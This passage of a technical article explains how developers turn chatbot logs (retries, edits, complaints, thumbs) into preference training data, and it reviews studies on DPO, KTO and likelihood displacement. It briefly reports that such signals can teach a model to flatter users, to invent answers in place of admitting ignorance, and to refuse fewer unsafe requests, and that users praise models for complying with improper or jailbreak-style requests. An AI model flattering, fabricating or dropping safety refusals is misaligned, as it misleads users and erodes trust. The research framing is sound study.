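The left side is always zero, because every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. No set of scores can therefore fit these votes. The model fits them best by giving all three drafts the same score, which predicts a 50% chance for every comparison. DPO also gives each draft a single score, its implied reward. These rewards start out equal, so the loss on these pairs is already at its lowest before the first training step, and adding more votes in the same proportions would not change that.

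A perfect circle is an extreme case. More often, one taste outnumbers another and the model learns the majority's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' figure of 47.9% for complaints that would hold for every user gives a rough idea of how much feedback is personal. A human reviewer checked 165 of the automatic verdicts behind this figure and judged 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect. The rest were outside the reviewer's expertise. Developers could still use the personal complaints to adapt a model to the people who made them.

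The majority of pairs in a dataset may also come from a minority of users, because someone who retries a hundred times supplies a hundred pairs. The story prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues collected show how uneven contributions can be. The 275,635 prompts came from 14,404 internet addresses, an average of about 19 each. But the median address sent only two and three quarters of addresses sent six or fewer, so the busiest quarter supplied at least 86% of the prompts. Deshmukh and colleagues warn that an address is an imperfect stand-in for a person, since one person may use several and several people may share one.

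Developers can limit this kind of imbalance when they select data. Nie and colleagues capped each AI character at 3% of the conversations they selected. A similar cap for each user would keep a few heavy users from deciding how the landlord letter should sound.

### Errors that more data removes

Random errors favour either response equally often, so they tend to cancel out. Nie and colleagues tested this with preference pairs from their social chat product, each judged by three annotators. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on all the pairs, each included once with a label drawn at random from its three judgments. They then checked how often each model agreed with unanimous verdicts on other pairs.

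| Training labels | Model scores each response separately | Model reads both responses together |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| One random label per pair | 71.0% | 72.5% |

Random labels worked about as well as unanimous ones. One likely reason is that requiring agreement discards every disputed pair. The team cautions that its annotators judged how engaging a response was, and that tasks with a factual answer may need stricter agreement. The annotators also read both responses, unlike many people who press retry, so we can infer little from the result about errors that come from users' habits.

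Those errors can be systematic, meaning that they push in the same direction. If a cached answer loses votes because it appeared all at once, collecting more votes will measure the dislike of cached answers more precisely without removing the bias.

### The biases Meta found

Nie and colleagues describe four systematic errors that arose when they trained models to predict what users would do, but they don't say how large each one was.

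Users seldom gave a thumbs up to the chatbot's clarifying questions, but they did to the concrete answers that came later. The predictor therefore scored wordy answers above useful questions. If the chatbot asked the tenant how long the boiler had been broken, the question would get no credit, even though it led to a better letter.

Thumbs up also tended to come at the end of conversations, when the chatbot was thanking people or wishing them good night. A model trained to get more thumbs up could learn to flatter its users.

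The ratio of positive to negative labels varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could look accurate by recognising the kind of conversation without assessing the response. The predictors also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages, so a mediocre reply to an already delighted user could be scored too highly.

Retry pairs should avoid much of the bias that label ratios and users' earlier moods introduce into thumbs collected from unrelated conversations, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt in the same conversation. Pairing does not remove the bias toward wordy answers or warm goodbyes, because these are features of the responses themselves.

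### When users prefer the worse answer

A preference label can match what the user felt and still train the model to behave worse. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones and least satisfied with refusals. So if a user retries an honest "I don't know" until the chatbot makes up an answer, the resulting pair trains the model to make up answers rather than admit it doesn't know.

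Liu and colleagues found a related problem with praise. They ran an automatic toxicity scorer over user messages from WildChat and from LMSYS, a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena. In both datasets, messages that led to praised responses were slightly more toxic than a random sample. When the researchers read these messages, they found that people tended to praise the model for answering improper requests instead of refusing.

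On LMSYS, where people come to test models, the requests behind praised responses were of lower quality than average, and many were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules. On WildChat, the requests behind praised responses were of the highest quality, perhaps because users were pleased when the model handled a difficult task well. Praise may therefore be a reasonable label in one product but a dangerous one in another. Fewer than 3% of responses were refusals, and the share was about the same whether users praised the response, complained or did neither, so refusals probably explain few of the complaints.

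Users can also be wrong about what helps them, as the flashcard study shows. Its app counted how many attempts students needed to learn each word, so the researchers could compare the mnemonics students liked with the ones that worked. Ratings and learning agreed on the better mnemonic in 50.7% of 73 pairs, and side-by-side choices agreed with learning in 40.7% of 59 pairs. Individual students' ratings had almost no correlation with how quickly they learned the word ($r=-0.06$).

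With so few pairs, 40.7% is not clearly worse than chance. The number of attempts is also a rough measure of learning, because only a few students studied each mnemonic. But if students had a good sense of what helped them, some agreement should have shown up. The researchers combined both kinds of evidence into a single estimate of each mnemonic's effectiveness before training with DPO, since a mnemonic that students find offensive is a poor choice even if it works.

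### Mistakes in reading the next message

Developers who infer dissatisfaction from what users type next have to rely on software to read the messages, which adds errors. Liu and colleagues labelled each message in 109 conversations by hand. In later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback on the previous response. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. Two annotators agreed well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

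GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did much worse. Given whole conversations, it found only 35.9% of the feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Its overall accuracy was 41.6%, compared with 81.1% on short excerpts that always ended in feedback. Testing on hand-picked examples can therefore greatly overstate how well a detector will work on real logs.

Newer models do not solve the problem, because users don't always put their dissatisfaction into words. Saito and colleagues used conversations that Kim and colleagues collected, in which people marked the responses they disliked. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such a response, so random guessing would detect these messages with an average precision of 17.8%. GPT-5.1 reached about 26% from the user's message alone, and a small classifier trained for the task reached 33%.

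Showing GPT-5.1 the chatbot's response as well lowered its score to about 20%. In one case, the chatbot had explained how to write a search function, and the user replied with the name of another function, `displaySearchResults(results)`. The user had apparently moved on to the next piece of code, but the model classified the change of subject as dissatisfaction. Mistakes like this are unlikely to average out, because people often change the subject when the last answer was good enough. The detector will therefore tend to penalise answers that gave users what they needed.

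### What search engines learned from clicks

Search companies faced the same difficulty two decades ago. Clicks on search results are plentiful and easy to collect, but they are also easy to misread. News clicks can mislead too, since people can click on a headline and then dislike the story. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020) cites a finding that more than half of clicks on recommended news did not reflect readers' actual preferences.

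In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eye movements as they answered questions with Google. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked far more on the first. To find out why, the researchers secretly swapped the two results for some participants. In 17 searches, the second result was now more relevant and the participant clicked only one of the two; in 10 of these, they still clicked the first. People trusted Google's ranking. They also clicked on less relevant pages when the whole list was worse, so a click showed only that a result looked good compared with the others around it.

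The researchers dealt with this by treating clicks as comparisons. If someone clicks on the third result after passing over the second, the third probably looked better. Preferences inferred this way matched human judges 80.8% of the time, which is fairly close to the best one could expect, since the judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time. The method worked because people usually read from the top down and had therefore seen the result they skipped.

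Joachims and colleagues also tried a rule similar to the usual treatment of retries. Under this rule, when someone clicks on two results, the later click is taken to be on the better one. This was right 67.2% of the time in the first phase of the study and 46.9% in the second, when most participants saw a rearranged list. The margins of error were wide, at 12 to 14 points, but the results did not justify trusting the rule. People given a bad list seemed to look through more of it before their first click, so that click was already well informed.

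Another of their rules shows how a label can look accurate for the wrong reason. It labelled a clicked result as better than the one just below it, and these labels agreed with the judges 84.1% of the time. But Google had put the better results higher, so a user who always blindly clicked the first result would have produced labels that were 62.4% correct. Labels from retries have a similar weakness. If a developer upgrades the chatbot and some second drafts come from the newer model, the later draft will often be better even when users press retry at random.

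Joachims (2007) reports that preferences inferred from clicks were reasonably accurate across chains of reworded searches as well as within a single search. Comparisons may therefore also be useful in conversations where users rephrase their requests. The finding may not carry over fully, though, because people can scan short search summaries in seconds, while a chatbot's answers may take minutes to read.

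In the landlord letter example, a tenant who opens both drafts and then copies one comes closest to a search user who passes over a result. Going back to copy the first draft is especially informative because it goes against the order in which the drafts appeared. A tenant who presses retry and then closes the window shows much less about which draft they prefer, and may not have read the second one.

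## Turning conversation logs into training pairs

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler and gets a chatty first draft. She presses retry, gets a firmer one and types "Give him a deadline". The third draft gives the landlord 14 days. She changes 14 to 7 in the chatbot's editor, deletes a sentence, copies the letter and writes "thanks".

A developer can turn this log into training data in four main ways.

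| Method | Prompt | Chosen or good | Rejected or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Original request | Draft 2, by the deployed model | Draft 1, by the deployed model |
| Edit | Conversation before draft 3 | Draft 3 as the tenant edited it | Draft 3, by the deployed model |
| Rewrite | Original request | A new draft with a deadline, by a model of the developer's choice | Draft 2, by the deployed model |
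| Single labels | Whatever came before each draft | Draft 3, by the deployed model | Drafts 1 and 2, by the deployed model |

Draft 2 is chosen in the retry pair and rejected in the rewrite pair. Both labels can be correct, because draft 2 can be better than draft 1 and worse than a letter with a deadline. The methods also differ in who wrote the chosen response, which matters because a model usually learns more from text it could have written itself.

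### Pairing a discarded response with the one the user kept

To build a retry pair, the developer's software finds a prompt with several responses, marks the one the user kept as chosen and stores it with one the user discarded. The deployed model wrote both, so the pair is near-policy if the developer is training that same model. If a user retries five times, pairing the last response with each earlier one produces five pairs from a single decision. Storing only one of them keeps that decision from being counted five times.

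A complaint followed by a revised answer can supply a similar pair, such as drafts 2 and 3, but it is unclear which prompt to store, because draft 3 answers a demand that the tenant made only after draft 2. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare revised answers with the originals in LMSYS conversations. The revised answer won 58% of the time when the reward model was given both the request and the complaint, but only 25% when it was given the request alone.

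Such pairs are also rare. In *DRIFT*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) counted them in 88,920 ChatGPT conversations. About 12% of the conversations contained a dissatisfied message and 5% a satisfied one, but a revised answer turned a dissatisfied user into a satisfied one in only 491. For most complaints, the log contains a bad answer but no good one to pair it with.

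### Pairing a response with the user's edit

When the tenant edits draft 3, she supplies the missing good answer herself. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) developed a way to train on such edits in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. Coactive learning assumes that the user's version is better than the model's, but not that it is the best possible. For example, the tenant may fix the deadline but leave a clumsy opening sentence.

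The quality of an edit depends on how much of the possible improvement it achieves. Let $R$ be the user's own score for a text, $y$ the model's draft, $\bar y$ the edited version and $y^*$ the best possible response. Edits have quality $\alpha$ if

$$R(x,\bar y)-R(x,y)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(R(x,y^*)-R(x,y)\big)-\xi$$

where $\xi$ is an allowance for edits that help too little or do harm. If the draft scores 4 out of 10, the edited letter 6 and the best possible letter 9, the edit gains 2 of the 5 missing points. That makes $\alpha=0.4$ with no allowance. Tucker and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far the model's responses fall short of the best ones on average. The limit is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so edits that achieve half as much double it, and it rises with the average $\xi$.

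In one algorithm, the current model writes a response, the user improves it, and the developer takes a DPO step once enough pairs have accumulated, typically 64. The rejected response is on-policy or very nearly so, while the chosen one is partly the user's work. DPO handles this mixture well because the text before the first edit is the same in both responses. That text adds the same amount to both log-probabilities and cancels in the loss, so the training signal begins at the first word the user changed.

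In the experiments, an expert language model, which the team had already trained on preference data, made the improvements instead of people. In one version, the expert rewrote only the end of each response, and replacing the last five tokens was enough to make a seven-billion-parameter model better at summarising. In another, it wrote several full responses and returned the one that beat the model's by the smallest amount. After this training, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to those of the starting model 67% of the time, versus 56% after training on correctly labelled comparisons between two of the model's own summaries.

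The researchers also tested wrong labels by storing the expert's best attempt as chosen even when it failed to beat the model's response. More than 35% of the summarisation pairs were mislabelled late in training, yet the final win rate was 67%. These errors were fairly mild, because the wrongly chosen text was the best that a good model could produce. Users' edits can also cause other problems: if the tenant adds her landlord's name, which the chatbot couldn't have known, the pair could teach the model to make up names.

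### Pairing a response with a rewrite

Most users who complain don't fix the text themselves, so a model has to write the better version. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built a dataset this way from 148,715 WildChat conversations. GPT-4 picked out messages that showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Its labels agreed fairly well with human labels on satisfaction (a kappa of 0.69) and less well on dissatisfaction (0.50). GPT-4 then summarised what each user wanted, for example short and direct answers. The prompt in each pair is the conversation up to the answer that drew the feedback.

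The dataset has two versions, which differ in which models write the responses. In the expert version, the rejected response is the ChatGPT answer that the user complained about, and GPT-4 writes the chosen one with the summary in its instructions. In the on-policy version, the model being trained writes both responses, using the summary only for the chosen one, so the pair doesn't include the original ChatGPT answer. Because some users had asked for explicit or harmful content, the team also instructed the models to keep the chosen responses safe.

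Small models often failed to follow the summaries. When GPT-4 was shown the user's wishes, it preferred the chosen response in over 70% of the expert pairs but only about half of the on-policy pairs. The team discarded the on-policy pairs that failed this check, which left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs per model, compared with 20,281 in the expert version.

Shi and colleagues trained three small models on the chosen responses and then ran DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they did the same with prompts from UltraFeedback, a general dataset without user feedback, with GPT-4 picking the best of several responses. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed baseline model.

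| Training data | Phi 3 | LLaMA 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.3% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| WildFeedback, expert | 34.9% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4's responses | 32.5% | 32.2% | 40.6% |
| WildFeedback, on-policy | 29.0% | 30.1% | 42.6% |
| UltraFeedback, model's own responses | 27.2% | 28.8% | 38.3% |

Both versions of WildFeedback improved every model. But UltraFeedback improved them nearly as much, so most of the gain probably came from training on good responses rather than from user feedback. The feedback seems to add a few points at most, and Qwen 2 did slightly better without it when GPT-4 wrote the responses. The two datasets also use different prompts, which could explain a difference this small.

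WildFeedback did better on a test closer to its purpose, which used 540 held-out requests from conversations containing user feedback. LLaMA 3 trained on the expert version of WildFeedback beat the same model trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%. When the judge also saw what the user had wanted, its win rate rose to 50.8%.

### Keeping the real complaint and sampling a new answer

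In *DRIFT*, the rejected response is a ChatGPT answer that a real user complained about, and the chosen response is a fresh sample from the model being trained. The model generates this sample from the whole conversation, including the complaint and an instruction to improve the answer. After one pass of DPO, the updated model generates new chosen responses for the same complaints. In the landlord letter example, draft 2 would stay the rejected response and be paired with a new chosen letter in each round.

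Wang and colleagues started with a short round of DPO on the 491 natural pairs, then compared three methods on Qwen2.5 models. Iterative DPO also has the current model write the chosen response with access to the complaint, but has the same model write the rejected response without it. SPIN uses real answers that satisfied users as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. The table shows the seven-billion-parameter model's WildBench scores after two rounds of training. WildBench is a test built from difficult requests by real users.

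| Method | Who wrote the chosen response | Who wrote the rejected response | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 48.7 |
| DRIFT | Current model, with the complaint | ChatGPT | 51.7 |
| DRIFT without the complaint | Current model | ChatGPT | 51.0 |
| Iterative DPO | Current model, with the complaint | Current model, without it | 46.2 |
| SPIN | ChatGPT | Current model | 37.9 |

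DRIFT and iterative DPO used all of the roughly 11,000 complaints, while SPIN had only about 4,000 answers that had satisfied users. DRIFT still scored 51.1 when it used a set of about 4,000. Over five rounds, its score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth and fell to 51.2 in the fifth. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 55.1 to 58.3 in two rounds.

To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues argue mathematically that SPIN's training signal fades as its model comes to resemble the satisfied answers, because the chosen and rejected responses become alike. They argue that DRIFT keeps a useful signal as long as enough of its pairs are correctly ordered and the model has not yet learned to separate them. But a fading signal would leave the model unchanged, so it doesn't explain why SPIN's score had already fallen to 42.9 after one round. A simpler explanation is that SPIN trained the model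 to imitate a weaker one. Many of the ChatGPT answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of which scores 30.0 on WildBench, far below the starting model.

This also makes DRIFT's gain hard to interpret. The model saw the user's complaint before writing the chosen response, and ChatGPT wrote the rejected one, so the two responses differ in ways unrelated to whether the user was right. Seeing the complaint made little difference, since the score dropped by less than a point when the model wrote its responses from the original prompt alone.

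A more serious problem is that the chosen and rejected responses have different authors. If ChatGPT's answers were usually worse than the model's, training against any of them might have helped, whether or not a user had complained. The team also ran DRIFT on UltraFeedback, keeping that dataset's rejected responses and sampling new chosen ones. Those rounds involved no user complaints, yet the smaller model reached 50.3 and the larger one 59.3, about as high as with real complaints. Isolating the value of the complaints would require drawing the rejected responses from ChatGPT answers that nobody had complained about and checking whether the gain disappeared.

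Some of the improvement may come from length too. The larger model's answers became 22% longer, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 36.7% to 45.3%. Its length-controlled win rate rose only from 43.6% to 44.9%, and training on the 491 natural pairs alone had already raised it to 45.8%.

### Rewriting with the model being trained

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* avoids the difference in authors by replacing all of ChatGPT's answers. The researchers kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were training, write new answers. Where a user had asked for changes, Llama revised its answer accordingly. The revision became the chosen response and Llama's first answer the rejected one. The researchers also put a summary of each user's past preferences into the prompt, so that the model could learn one person's taste without applying it to everyone.

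This approach can fail because the complaint was about a different text. If Llama's first letter to the landlord already contains a deadline, "Give him a deadline" doesn't apply to it, and the revision may be worse. The team therefore used a reward model to discard revisions that scored below the answer they replaced, along with pairs of low overall quality. In a test based on real users' histories, training raised the win rate by 23.4 points with this filter and 2.5 points without it.

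The same study tested whether the complaints themselves helped by having Llama write its second answers without seeing the first answer or the complaint. In the table, the user-based test compares answers with ChatGPT's originals, taking the user's history into account.

| Training | User-based test | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
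| Revisions written with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Most of the gain came without the complaints. Including them added nearly six points on the test that takes users' tastes into account but almost nothing on general questions, which is roughly what one would expect if many complaints are personal. Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10.

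The method also worked for mathematics with simulated users, raising average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users pointed out mistakes in solutions, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but did not correct them. Human annotators had already located the mistakes, so the comments were far more reliable than those of ordinary users.

### Using good and bad labels without pairs

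A developer can also skip the pairing by using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only single responses labelled good or bad. Most user signals come in this form. *KTO* (2024), which introduced the method, found that it did as well as or better than methods based on preference pairs. The method is named after the psychologists behind prospect theory, which holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to image generators, gives the example of judging a sum of money against one's current wealth.

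In DPO, each response is judged against the other one in its pair. In KTO, the comparison is with a reference point $z$, which measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. It equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two, averaged over prompts. With $\hat r_\theta$ for the DPO-implied reward, the losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{good}}=\lambda_g\big(1-\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-z)\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{bad}}=\lambda_b\big(1-\sigma(z-\hat r_\theta(x,y))\big)$$

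Training therefore raises the reward of a good response above $z$ and lowers the reward of a bad one below it. Developers can balance the two kinds of label with the weights $\lambda_g$ and $\lambda_b$. For the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied conversations in *DRIFT*, each good label would need about 2.4 times the weight of a bad one. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, argues that treating good and bad labels separately makes the method robust when one is much more common.

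KTO also differs from DPO in how it handles labels that contradict what the model has learned. It scales each example's gradient in proportion to $\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u=\hat r_\theta-z$. This factor is 0.25 when the reward equals the reference point $z$, but only 0.10 for a response marked good whose reward is 2 below $z$. In DPO, the corresponding weight rises from 0.50 at a margin of 0 to 0.88 at a margin of −2. A stray click that contradicts a well-learned preference therefore does less harm under KTO, but the model also learns less from a correct label when its existing preference is badly wrong.

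Single labels lose some information. In the tenant's log, drafts 1 and 2 both count as bad, although draft 2 was probably an improvement. But if she had complained about draft 1 and left, KTO could still have used that draft, whereas a retry pair would have needed a second one.

Liu and colleagues used KTO to train two seven-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Vicuna, on answers that users had praised or complained about. Training on answers from WildChat raised Mistral's MTBench score from 3.1 to 5.1 out of 10 and its WildBench score from −19.0 to 11.7. Training on answers from LMSYS barely improved it. Vicuna, which started as a much better chatbot, stayed about level on MTBench, but its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with WildChat and to 21.3 with LMSYS.

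Differences between the models that wrote the answers may explain part of this. ChatGPT wrote those in WildChat, while a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna wrote most of those in LMSYS, so Mistral had more to learn from WildChat. The labels were also unreliable, because they came from the GPT-4o-mini detector that missed most of the feedback in full conversations.

### Learning from the next message word by word

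Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither pairs nor labels. They put the user's next message into the prompt and measure how this changes the model's probability for each token of the answer it follows. If a token has probability $p$ without that message and $q$ with it, the training signal for the token is

$$A=\log\frac{q}{p}$$

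Suppose draft 2 asks the landlord to fix the boiler "at your convenience". The model might give "convenience" a probability of 30% at that point, but only 5% with "Give him a deadline" added to its context. The signal is then $\log(0.05/0.30)=-1.79$. Training on it makes the word less likely and hardly changes the rest of the letter, whereas DPO would lower the probability of draft 2 as a whole.

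The method also handles changes of subject, which dissatisfaction detectors tend to misclassify. When a user asked for an email and then asked for 27 times 4, the signal was close to zero throughout the email, so there was almost nothing to learn from it. But the method has no way to distinguish requests that should be followed from those that should not, and users could push the model towards unsafe behaviour by rewarding it in their replies.

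In principle the model being trained should write the answers itself, but Kleine Buening and colleagues used about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback with answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, accepting that this biases the calculation. Qwen3-8B still improved slightly on every test, rising from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2. With conversations drawn at random from WildChat, it reached 50.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and its score on difficult mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Choosing conversations with clear feedback therefore helped, but the method did not depend on it.

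The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9% to 46.1%, and lost about a point on the difficult questions. Training it only to imitate the logged answers halved its original AlpacaEval 2 score to 18.9%, so the users' messages must have contributed something that the logged answers did not.

### Does the text of a complaint help?

If a complaint is useful, a rewrite based on it should make better training data than one written without it. Liu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, once from the request alone and once from the request, the original answer and the complaint. They then trained Vicuna and Mistral to imitate the rewrites, without DPO, using 20,000 conversations each time.

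| Conversations and model | MTBench, without complaint | MTBench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaints improved three of the four scores on MTBench and lowered all four on WildBench. Mistral still ended far above its starting point because of GPT-4o-mini's better answers, but Vicuna ended below its starting score of 26.0. Selecting conversations that contained a complaint didn't help on WildBench either, since rewrites of randomly chosen answers did slightly better there than rewrites of answers that had drawn complaints.

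Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes follows the requests less closely. Their comparison of the rewrites supports this. A reward model given only the original request preferred the rewrite based on the complaint 19% of the time, compared with 48% when it was also given the complaint. For example, a letter with a seven-day deadline may be right for this tenant, but it doesn't fit a request for only a polite reminder.

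Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges instead. In their revision experiment, both models fixed more of the real answers when given the complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not shown the complaint, then compared the revisions made with and without it. It preferred those made without the complaint, by 55% to 33% for the large model and 52% to 35% for the small one.

Even when only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge picked that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The researchers found that revisions made without a complaint more often changed tone or formatting, and they argue that judges reward these changes and overlook corrections.

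Their evidence is strongest where they knew the right answer. They made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers to technical questions, for example by reversing a condition in code, and wrote complaints that explained how to fix the errors. The automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the error agreed well with human annotators (kappa 0.81). In the decisive cases, the judge picked the corrected answer 81% of the time for the small model but only 55% for the large one. Judges can miss real corrections, especially of errors that strong models also fail to spot. Complaints can also be useful without an explanation, since telling the small model only that its answer was wrong raised its success rate by about 10 points.

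The argument is much weaker for real conversations. Kappa there was only 0.24, so the check's verdicts often differed from people's on whether an answer had been fixed. Each decisive case depends on two of these verdicts, a pass for one revision and a fail for the other, so some of these cases are probably not decisive. The check was also given the complaint, while the judge was given only the original request. A judge that prefers the polite reminder to the seven-day ultimatum may therefore be choosing the better response to the original request, rather than the one that fixes the complaint.

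Bias in the judges does not easily explain the training results either. GPT-4 scored both of Liu and colleagues' tests, so a general bias against complaint-based training should have lowered the MTBench scores too. The bias could be stronger on WildBench's harder questions, which would explain part of the gap. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they did not train any models, so this is untested.

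The two sets of results are compatible if a complaint helps a model repair one answer but doesn't reliably show what other users want. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out the roughly half of complaints that applied only to the user who made them, while Liu and colleagues trained on complaints of every kind. A developer who wants to use "Give him a deadline" should first decide whether most tenants would want one. If not, the rewritten letter should be paired with a prompt that asks for a deadline.

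## Why a model learns more from its own responses

The DPO loss treats responses the same regardless of who wrote them, but models usually improve more when trained on their own responses. Researchers have offered several explanations. Some are theorems about simplified models, and others are conjectures that fit the experiments.

### Pairs the model would never write

Suppose a model can give only three responses, A, B and C, and the dataset contains one pair, with A chosen and B rejected. The model gives each response a score called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the total. A DPO step on this pair raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. The table shows the effect of raising A's logit by 1 and lowering B's by 1, for a model that often writes A and B and for one that almost never does.

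| Response | Likely pair, before | After | Unlikely pair, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| B (rejected) | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| C (not in the data) | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

In both cases the log-probability of A has risen by 2 relative to B, so with $\beta=0.1$ the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598. The two models can't be told apart by their loss alone, even though the first now writes A three times out of four and the second still writes C 997 times in a thousand.

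The reason is that a small change $\delta_i$ in each logit changes the probabilities by about

$$\Delta p_i\approx p_i\,(\delta_i-\bar\delta)$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average change, weighted by probability. A response with almost no probability has almost none to give up, and it needs a very large push to gain much.

A, B and C are better read as kinds of letter, such as firm, friendly and rambling, because any single letter is very improbable. A letter with a log-probability of −80 has a chance of about 1 in $10^{35}$, even if the model wrote it. The model uses the same weights for all its letters, so training on one firm letter makes other firm letters more likely too. A letter sampled from the model usually belongs to a kind it writes often, while another author's letter may not. How far training on one kind affects another has to be measured by experiment, because it can't be worked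 out from the arithmetic alone.

The example also shows a weakness of on-policy data. If A is an excellent letter that the model writes once in a thousand attempts, pairs of its own samples will nearly always compare one C with another. Stored data can include A if a better writer produced it. This may partly explain why *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* found on-policy data about three times as effective as stored data for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, which started out much weaker.

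### When the chosen response becomes less likely

In the three-response example, a DPO step always makes A more likely, but in real models the chosen response often loses probability along with the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

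Displacement can happen because a language model computes each word's logit by multiplying a vector for the word by a shared vector for the context, so any change to the context vector moves the logits of all words at once. Suppose each vector is a single number, and the words' numbers measure agreement, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If the model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the gradient moves the context number in the direction of the difference between their numbers, $(-1)-(-2)=+1$. Increasing the context number by 1 changes the logits by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never".

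If the model started at 80% "No", 15% "Never" and 5% "Yes", it ends at 65%, 5% and 30%. The loss has fallen because "No" fell by a smaller proportion than "Never". But the model now answers "Yes", the opposite of what the developer wanted, six times as often.

These numbers are invented, but Razin and colleagues saw the same thing in real models. They trained each model on one prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and the chosen and rejected responses were single words. The table gives averages over ten runs.

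| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word, start → lowest | Words with an opposite or different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |

In the last row, the probability shifted to variants such as lowercase "yes", so the displacement was benign. Displacement was catastrophic when the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings.

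Razin and colleagues proved that, for single-word responses, the chosen word does worse the more closely its vector aligns with that of the rejected word, and the more closely other likely words align with the difference between the two. The proof treats the context vectors as numbers that training can adjust freely, and assumes very small steps. For longer responses they derived a similarity score from the same analysis, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

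$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

Here $S_w$ is the sum of the model's context vectors over all the words of the chosen response, and $S_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score is high when the model represents the two responses similarly. In tests on groups of 512 pairs, the chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of characters or words that differed between the two responses did not predict the losses.

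Displacement made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests after DPO training that was meant to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop.

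These were the models' own responses. When the team instead trained on human-labelled responses from a range of other models, the chosen responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not fall. Displacement is therefore a poor argument for on-policy data. It happens when the two responses in a pair are too similar, as one model's two attempts at the same prompt often are, so a developer who collects retries can expect many pairs of nearly identical landlord letters.

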